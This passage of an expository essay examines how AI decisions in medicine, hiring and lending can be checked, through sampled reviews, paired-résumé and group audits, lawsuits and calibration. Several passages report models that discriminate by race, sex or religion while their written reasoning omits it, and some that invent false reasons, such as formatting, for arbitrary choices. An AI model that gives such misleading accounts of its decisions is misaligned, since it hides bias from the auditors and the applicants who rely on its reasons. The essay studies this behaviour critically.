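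A more specific explanation can make correct advice more useful without helping the reviewer catch wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the X-ray, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians shown the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those shown similar images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

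The most encouraging results come from tasks where an explanation lets people check the answer easily. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze alone, and when they earned more for being right. An explanation of a maze solution is close to a proof, though, because anyone can trace the proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall.

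Parts of a medical recommendation resemble the maze. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer system in which an agent calls separate tools to analyze images and search databases, and attaches a source to each intermediate result. A doctor can open the source behind one doubtful result without reconstructing the whole argument. She could check the man's kidney test or his stroke score this way within a minute. She can't look up whether his risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit of the drug, because no document contains the answer. Independent evidence makes her most reliable on the facts and the rules, which software could often check as well. It helps her less with weighing risk against benefit, which is the judgment the hospital wanted a doctor to make.

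A clinician might do better by forming her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation, so that she has to look again if the two disagree. But this takes as long as doing the work without AI, and hospitals usually buy such systems to save that time.

### Reviewing a sample in Utah

An organization that can't review every decision can review some of them. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues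 prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the last stage, physicians review a sample each week.

Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription. From then on, physicians are auditing the system, and how much they learn depends on how many prescriptions they look at. If the system is wrong at a rate r and errors occur independently, the chance that n randomly chosen prescriptions include at least one error is

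1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1% of prescriptions contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 299. These are also the physician's chances of catching an error if she recognizes every one she sees. If she recognizes only a share s of them, her chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ, where r is the error rate and n is the sample size. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists still answered correctly about a fifth of the time, and the most experienced nearly half the time.

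| Prescriptions reviewed | She recognizes every error | Half of them | One in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 63% |

If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a perfect reviewer checking 20 a week would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Finding one wouldn't show whether the rate was 1% or 5%. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors among the first 100 patients, an error rate of up to about 3% is still plausible at the usual 95% level. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Five hundred cases would have only a 39% chance of including a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

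These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, because the system doesn't handle severe cases or prescribe pills, and most mistakes would probably be minor and reversible. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that prevents clots, because a single missed error could cause a fatal bleed.

Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. This is reassuring only if the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Otherwise, the figure may partly reflect deference to the system. The reviewers' independence also matters, because the company's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

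An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, raised the same concern. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, says instead that they review 250 renewals for each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. With a 10% sample, physicians would have reviewed 299 prescriptions only after the system had issued about 3,000. If the error rate were 1%, about 30 of those would be wrong.

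The first five months of results came from a small number of cases that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

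Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. This gives Nolla a reason to find errors that reviewing a sample would miss. But the state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA's guidance suggests that it is a device, because it analyzes images for a medical purpose and, after the first stage, no professional reviews its recommendation before the patient receives the prescription.

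A random sample is also a poor way to find errors that mainly affect one group. Suppose that 5% of Nolla's patients have dark skin and the system gets a fifth of their prescriptions wrong but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is again 1%, so a random sample of 20 prescriptions has an 18% chance of including an error. A sample of 20 drawn only from patients with dark skin would have a 99% chance of including one, but the physicians would have to suspect the problem before they chose the sample.

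## Testing hiring systems for discrimination

Auditors of hiring systems know in advance which groups to examine, because discrimination law lists them, but they still learn little from reading rejections one at a time. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a payroll job all lack experience with the employer's accounting software. A screening system rejects 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones, and gives the missing experience as the reason for each rejection. The reason is true, and it is sound because the job uses that software. It is also faithful in one sense, if adding the experience to any rejected résumé would get that applicant an interview. To see the problem, an auditor has to read the other 100 files, which belong to the 60 white and 40 Black applicants the system passed despite the same lack of experience.

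US employment law forbids disparate treatment. It also keeps a version of the effects test that Regulation B dropped for lenders. Under this test, a practice that screens out far more people from one group (disparate impact) is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is related to the job. The payroll system might violate either rule. An auditor can check by changing one fact on a résumé and seeing whether the decision changes, or by comparing how often applicants from each group succeed.

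### Paired applications

In a paired-application test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a marker of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that invented applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

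Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models in the role of employer. They used 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model saw one candidate at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

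Only the pairs that get different answers show an effect of the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

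χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The test statistic is 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time. The model was roughly as biased as human recruiters. Gao and colleagues put the gap at large US companies at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The field experiment's headline figure was 2.1 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The researchers also compared men with women in 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and ten of the other 12 favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The table gives the results for five models. Positive numbers mean that a model favoured white names or men.

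| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it and included only one model from before 2024. Reversing the bias doesn't solve an employer's legal problem, because US law also protects white and male applicants.

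A model that shows a small gap in this test may still discriminate in a real hiring system. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found models that showed almost no bias until the prompt included realistic details. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, although every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In commercial models, asking for reasoning before the decision removed a similar gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An auditor therefore has to test the employer's own prompt and settings, and repeat the test when either changes.

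### Markers that survive anonymization

Some employers delete names before screening, but the rest of a résumé can still suggest a candidate's ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this on 18 models with résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. They wrote one neutral résumé per job and made 40 versions of it by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The work experience and qualifications stayed the same.

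The models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages, and they treated the groups differently. When a model had to choose between a marked résumé and the neutral one, Chinese men came first among the eight groups, with an average rank of 1.32, and Indian candidates came last. When it scored each résumé separately, Chinese men again came first and Malay women came last.

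Tan and colleagues also asked the models to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before deciding. On average, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the direct comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring task. But the gap narrowed in some models and widened in others, and no statistical test showed a consistent direction. Explanations may amplify bias in particular models, and an employer can't rely on them to reduce it.

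These results are harder to interpret than those from tests that change only a name, because a hobby or language can matter to the job. A recruiter might reasonably prefer an engineer who has been in a robotics club. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked similarly across kinds of occupation, and that the Chinese-associated version won most often in four models even when only the language differed. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, though an employer in Singapore might still find Mandarin useful. The résumés also deliberately combined several stereotypes, so the gaps measure how sensitive the models are to such cues and can't show how much discrimination real applicants face.

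### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Paired tests can also show whether a model's written reasoning would have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model never mentioned race or sex in its written reasoning, so someone reading it would have had no grounds to suspect bias, as with the hints planted in medical questions.

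An auditor who varies only race and sex will miss other influences. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for them:

1. A language model reads about 30 applications and proposes features that might affect a decision.
2. For each feature, it writes one version of an application that emphasizes the feature and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains itself.
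4. McNemar's test, adjusted for the number of features, shows whether the feature changes decisions more in one direction than the other.
5. Another language model checks whether the explanations cite the feature as a reason. If they do so in more than 30% of the changed decisions, the search drops the feature.

The researchers applied this to seven models that screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 points, without stating this in their output. In lending, three models favoured applicants with better English, and two of these also favoured a more formal tone. An auditor working from a list of protected groups might not have tested for tone.

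In one pair of loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. The model rejected one applicant, citing debts that were too high for the income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the model judged identical finances differently. Over 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

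Arcuschin and colleagues present the search as a source of suspicions, and it is useful for that. It found 85% of the hidden biases that they had planted in one model. However, it can only test features that someone or something proposes, and an edit may change more than the intended feature. The last step also removes biases that the model's output states openly, although stating a racial preference does not make it any more lawful. Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned demographic details so often that this step removed most of its biases from the final list.

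Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. They compared a model's activations for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find the direction u in which each pair of groups differed. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, including one where only the candidate's college suggested race. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It worked much better than the attempts to make a medical model act on hazards it had missed. However, an employer that rents a model through an online service can't edit the model's activations.

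### Selection rates and the impact ratio

A group audit doesn't require access to the system, as a paired test does, but only the results and each applicant's group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies have used since the 1970s, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact.

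Suppose a system screens 400 people:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

An auditor who compares applicants only by race finds rates of 40.5% for Black applicants and 47.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio of women's rate to men's is also 0.85. The system passes both comparisons, but the ratio for Black women is below 0.8.

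Group audits and paired tests can give opposite results. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs after removing names. GPT-4o gave a score at or above its median to 65.9% of Black candidates, 68.5% of white candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates. Yet Karvonen and Marks found that the same model could favour Black candidates over white ones with identical résumés. Both results can be true because real applicants differ in experience, education and the jobs they apply for, and only a paired test removes those differences.

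GPT-4o's lowest racial impact ratio was 0.774 (margin of error 0.071), for Native American candidates compared with Asian candidates. The lowest ratio for the researchers' own product was 0.957. The researchers all work for Eightfold, which sells the product, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required group audits since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to replace or substantially assist its decisions about candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary with the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

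The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews far fewer than half the applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and 53% of one group and 47% of the other score above the median. The published ratio is 0.89. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews 11.3% of the first group and 8.7% of the second, a ratio of 0.77.

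Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software assists a decision enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but only for violations that are found. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

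Even full compliance would do little for a rejected applicant. In the invented example, 14 of the 64 rejected Black women would have advanced if the system had selected Black women at the same rate as white men. A woman who reads the published ratio can't tell whether she was one of the 14, and the law gives her no right to reasons or a new decision. The figures may not even describe the employer that rejected her, because the auditor can sometimes use pooled data from other companies that use the same tool.

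### Whether the score identifies good candidates

A system that picked candidates by lottery would pass both kinds of test, since names would make no difference and every group would advance at about the same rate. But it would be useless to the employer, so an auditor also has to check validity, meaning whether the score measures what the job requires.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. The researchers started with a résumé that met an advertised job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones. Each model tested could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often it chose the better one. It gives ranges because two language models wrote the résumés.

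| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most models, nearly all failures were refusals to choose, which a person could resolve. But many employers configure their systems to rank everyone, and competitive jobs attract many candidates who differ only slightly. Performance also fell by about nine points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum.

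A valid system should decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates. When the résumés contained demographic cues, however, most models picked one more than 10% of the time. Some first rated the candidates equal and then gave a false reason for an arbitrary choice, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

These tests set a low bar, because having more of the listed qualifications doesn't guarantee better work. Anzenberg and colleagues instead used real outcomes, counting a candidate as successful if the employer invited her to an on-site interview, made her an offer or hired her. They reported an AUC of 0.85 for Eightfold's model and at most 0.77 for the language models. But a model can do well on this measure by reproducing recruiters' preferences, including bad ones. Neither study shows that a high score predicts good work, which an employer would want to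 prove when defending a practice that screens out one group more than another.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case on hiring software shows how hard it is to get evidence for any of these tests. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The judge rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let him pursue a disparate impact claim, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

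His lawyers argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on his résumé, could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse as a marker of race in an experiment, and the models they tested favoured candidates connected with it. Workday's tools are different software, so the result isn't evidence about them, but it makes it plausible that a system can react to a college.

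In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that a month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That order makes private lawsuits and state law more important.

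The plaintiffs have obtained some records. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought, according to PPC Land's *workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. But on May 29, 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its internal bias tests or its customers' applicant data. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the underlying data, and Workday's contracts give employers ownership of the applicant data. Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs the results.

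*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge let a claim proceed that the software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability. "Two years without a job" looks like a lawful reason in any single rejection. Whether the criterion unfairly screens out disabled people depends on how often they have such gaps and whether the gaps predict poor work.

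The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data they obtained don't include it. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used the disputed features and from nearly 500 that didn't.

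The last argument is weaker than it seems, because most applications fail with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite figures of 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. Any difference between groups would appear in their success rates, and nobody can calculate those by age without knowing applicants' ages. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

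### California's rules

California has done more than the *Mobley* court to make employers keep the necessary evidence. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, which took effect on October 1, 2025, require employers to keep applications and the related data from automated decision systems for four years. The regulations don't require bias tests, but a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An employer that wants a court to consider its tests would presumably have to disclose them, which would make it hard to claim privilege as Workday did.

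California's discrimination law may cover applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state. In the June ruling, the judge rejected Workday's argument to the contrary because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters.

Larger businesses that already use automated technology for hiring must comply with separate privacy regulations by January 1, 2027. They must notify applicants before using the technology and, on request, explain the system's logic and how they used its output to reach the decision. Applicants can generally opt out, but an employer can refuse if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception would need evidence of validity and fairness.

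The privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decisions. An employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the output review it, with the authority to change the result. People who selected candidates with a biased AI's help mostly picked the ones it favored. Adding such a reviewer could therefore remove the applicant's right to an explanation without making the decision fairer.

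## Checking outcomes and institutions instead of reasons

Losing an explanation would matter less to an applicant or a patient if someone had measured how often the system is right. Several philosophers and doctors think that an organization's permission to use an AI system should depend on such measurements, and that a missing explanation is no reason to reject a system that works.

### The case for measured results

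The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being certain how it works. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a careful test of whether a treatment works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that he warned that any preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk and called a blanket preference for simpler ones "a lethal prejudice".

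In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods of explaining a model after the fact offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous testing instead, both where a model was developed and elsewhere. Rajpurkar and colleagues at Harvard later found that the heatmaps some clinics use when AI reads X-rays were not yet reliable enough to validate an individual decision, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. A poor explanation may also be worse than none. Babic and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations give people a false impression of understanding the model, which they call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

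Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to finance and criminal justice. They define validation as ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, and they classify systems by validity and explainability. If nobody had tested Dana's four-line scorecard, it would be explainable but "pre-valid", and so in their view unsuitable for high-stakes use. A well-tested neural network would be valid but opaque, and they would regulate it through independent audits, further testing after release and liability for failures. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, so they expect developers to provide explanations wherever the burden is reasonable. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

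Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, add a mathematical argument. Let A be the set of all models that could perform a task, and E the explainable ones among them. Because E is part of A,

highest accuracy in E ≤ highest accuracy in A.

Requiring explainability therefore can't raise the best achievable accuracy, and it may lower it. But this doesn't help a hospital choose between two products, because no developer searches the whole of A, and the two maximums may be equal. Measuring the gap in practice requires a comparison on real data, such as Alcarva's comparison of lending models.

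### What averages leave out

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. A common objection to relying on results is that average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is right about an individual patient. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients overall but only 60% of those with a rare condition, who make up 2% of patients. It must then be right about 95.7% of everyone else, so its lower accuracy on the rare condition reduces the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

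Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data without needing an explanation of the output. This works for age or ethnicity, which a developer can tabulate, but less well for a fact that nobody recorded, such as the blood disorder that made the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue irrelevant to one patient.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because its effect depends on what doctors do with it. Experts often ignore a system they can't understand, even after watching it perform well. Suppose an opaque model is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60% of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, which is right 75% of the time. The doctors are then right in 84% of cases (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75). If they instead had a readable model that was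 right 87% of the time, and followed it in 90% of cases, they would be right in 85.8%.

This calculation assumes that doctors are no more likely to ignore wrong advice than right advice, and the experiments on human review suggest that explanations don't help them much to tell the two apart. Readable models may therefore help more because doctors are willing to use them than because doctors can catch their mistakes. The objection is also a reason for a hospital to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the system, as well as how often the system is right.

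A person refused a loan has a different complaint. Even if Dana's lender could prove that 95% of its decisions were right, she couldn't use that figure to find out that she was among the other 5%, or to find the stranger's missed payment. Partly for this reason, US law requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice. The 2023 editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify relying on AI for current patients, while explanations mainly help improve care for future ones. In lending, however, the current applicant may need the explanation more than anyone else.

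*"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fairness requires explainable AI when hospitals ration treatment, because patients who go without deserve a fair procedure as well as an accurate one. One of the publications in Blackman and Veerapen's review replies that fairness requires good reasons and a chance to challenge them, which an institution can provide without an explainable tool. This reply is convincing if a committee weighs the AI's score along with other evidence, but not if the score alone decides who gets a bed, because the committee then has no reasons of its own to give.

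### How to check outcomes

A developer usually begins with a held-out test, setting aside cases with known outcomes before training and scoring the finished model on them. If the model is right about 90% of 1,000 such cases, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 people it is about 8 points, so a good overall result may reveal little about a small group.

When decisions depend on a threshold, the probabilities themselves also have to be right. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a probability s, a share s turns out to have the predicted outcome:

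P(y = 1 | p̂ = s) = s.

Suppose Dana's lender receives 1,000 applications, approves the 700 that score above 0.90, and waits for the loans to end.

| Model's estimate | Loans | Average estimate | Expected to repay | Repaid | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.93 | 200 | 0.92 | 184 | 174 | 87% |
| 0.93–0.96 | 250 | 0.94 | 235 | 235 | 94% |
| 0.96–1.00 | 250 | 0.98 | 245 | 245 | 98% |

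The model overestimated how many of the borrowers it barely approved would repay, even though the overall repayment rate looks healthy at 93% (654 of 700). Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about 1% of the time. If each loan in this group earned $500 when repaid and lost $4,500 on default, as Dana's would, the lender lost $30,000 on the group.

Calibration is still a property of groups, so it doesn't establish that the decision about any one applicant was epistemically correct. A model that gave every borrower a 93% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated here but useless for choosing among them. Or suppose half the borrowers with a score of 0.94 really have a 99% chance of repaying and the other half have an 89% chance. The table would show a perfect match at 94%, although the epistemically correct decision was to refuse the half with an 89% chance.

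A model can also pass both tests and still lead to bad decisions. In a case that recurs in the debate Blackman and Veerapen review, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had treated those patients aggressively in intensive care. A held-out test on the same records would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that had lowered those patients' risk. London replied that the model isn't biased if its task is to predict deaths under current practice. London is right, which means that validating a prediction doesn't show that decisions based on it are sound.

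A prospective trial tests an AI system's decisions by randomly assigning new patients to care with or without the system and comparing their outcomes. To detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial by the usual statistical standards needs about 3,200 patients in each group. Drug trial results often carry over to other hospitals, but the result for an AI system may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite an example from Thailand, where poor lighting made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during development.

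Results can also change over time in the same place, which engineers call drift. Suppose a lender expects 5% of each quarter's 1,000 loans to default. If only chance were at work, the number of defaults would fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of quarters, so 80 defaults would be a reason to investigate. But borrowers may take a year to default, and the lender will have approved thousands more loans by then. The lender can get an earlier warning by watching for changes in the applications, such as a rise in freelance income. Such a change means that the old test results may no longer apply, though it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

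### The applicants a lender never sees

The calibration table covers 700 people. The lender refused the other 300, so it will never learn whether they would have repaid. If r of them would have, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were normatively correct is

(654 + 300 − r)/1,000.

| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Correct refusals | Share of all decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | 89.4% |
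| 150 | 150 | 80.4% |
| 270 | 30 | 68.4% |

The lender's records are identical in every row. They are compatible with any value from 65.4% to 95.4%, and more years of the same records wouldn't narrow the range. The problem persists when the lender trains its next model on the loans it made. Dana's scorecard approves nobody with a missed payment, so a lender that used it would never collect evidence on whether a missed payment should count for so many points.

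The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 30 of the 300 and 24 of them repay. The best estimate is that 80% of the refused group would have repaid, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. The experiment costs the lender $15,000 and doesn't quite rule out that the average refused applicant was a break-even risk. A larger experiment would narrow the interval but cost more.

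The lender can reduce the cost by experimenting mostly near its threshold. At Dana's score of 0.86, the expected loss is only $200 a loan, compared with $2,000 for someone with an even chance of repaying. If the lender approves one in five applicants near the threshold and one in fifty of the rest, it counts each result from the first group as 5 people and each result from the second as 50. But borrowers can also be harmed, since someone who gets a loan by lottery and defaults is left with debt and a damaged record.

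Other remedies avoid lotteries but need stronger assumptions. If a lender assigns files to loan officers at random, the more lenient officers will approve some people whom the strict ones would have refused, and the lender can see how those people repay. It still learns nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses. A lender can also ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms. Or it can assume that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded features, but this fails if officers refused people because of something they noticed and didn't record.

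Employers face a more severe version of this problem, because a firm that hires 10 of 1,000 applicants sees the work of only 1% of them. It can interview a few rejected candidates at random, which costs little and harms nobody. Hospitals usually learn what happened to every patient, but only under the treatment each one received. They can assign treatments at random only when doctors don't know which is better, so a hospital can't use randomization to test a model's advice to withhold a proven drug.

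### Six conditions for using a system

If outcomes are incomplete and explanations unreliable, regulators could ask whether the organizations around a system would notice and correct its mistakes. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to use AI should depend on that oversight instead of on access to the model's internal workings. They think evidence about those workings is useful but shouldn't decide the matter. They rely partly on the disputed gap between a medical model's internal activations and its warnings, but their argument doesn't need it, because a model can be perfectly understood and still have no one monitoring it.

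They distinguish three classes of verifier:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof assistants, give decisive answers within a specified system.
- Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give probabilistic answers. Software test suites belong here too, because they are incomplete.
- Social-normative verifiers are institutions that review decisions affecting people's rights and opportunities, such as those about credit and jobs.

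Konrad and colleagues then require each use of a system, which they call a deployment, to meet six conditions. They grade how well existing rules in several fields secure each condition: high (H) if law or routine practice provides it, medium (M) if it is partial or voluntary, and low (L) if it is minimal or hard to use in practice.

| Condition | What it requires | Medicine | Credit | Employment |
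|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorized purpose | H | H | H |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | H | M | M |
| Monitoring | Someone detects failures and drift after release | L | L | M |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | H | H | M |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | M | H | M |
| Revocation | Agreed triggers exist for withdrawing the system | M | M | L |

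For a deployment d, let vᵢ(d) be 1 if it meets condition i and 0 if it doesn't. The verification coverage of d is

VC_min(d) = min over i of vᵢ(d).

A deployment with a single zero is therefore not permitted, however well it scores otherwise. If a system had no route of appeal but full marks otherwise, an equally weighted average would give it 0.83 (five points out of six), which sounds good, while taking the minimum would give it 0.

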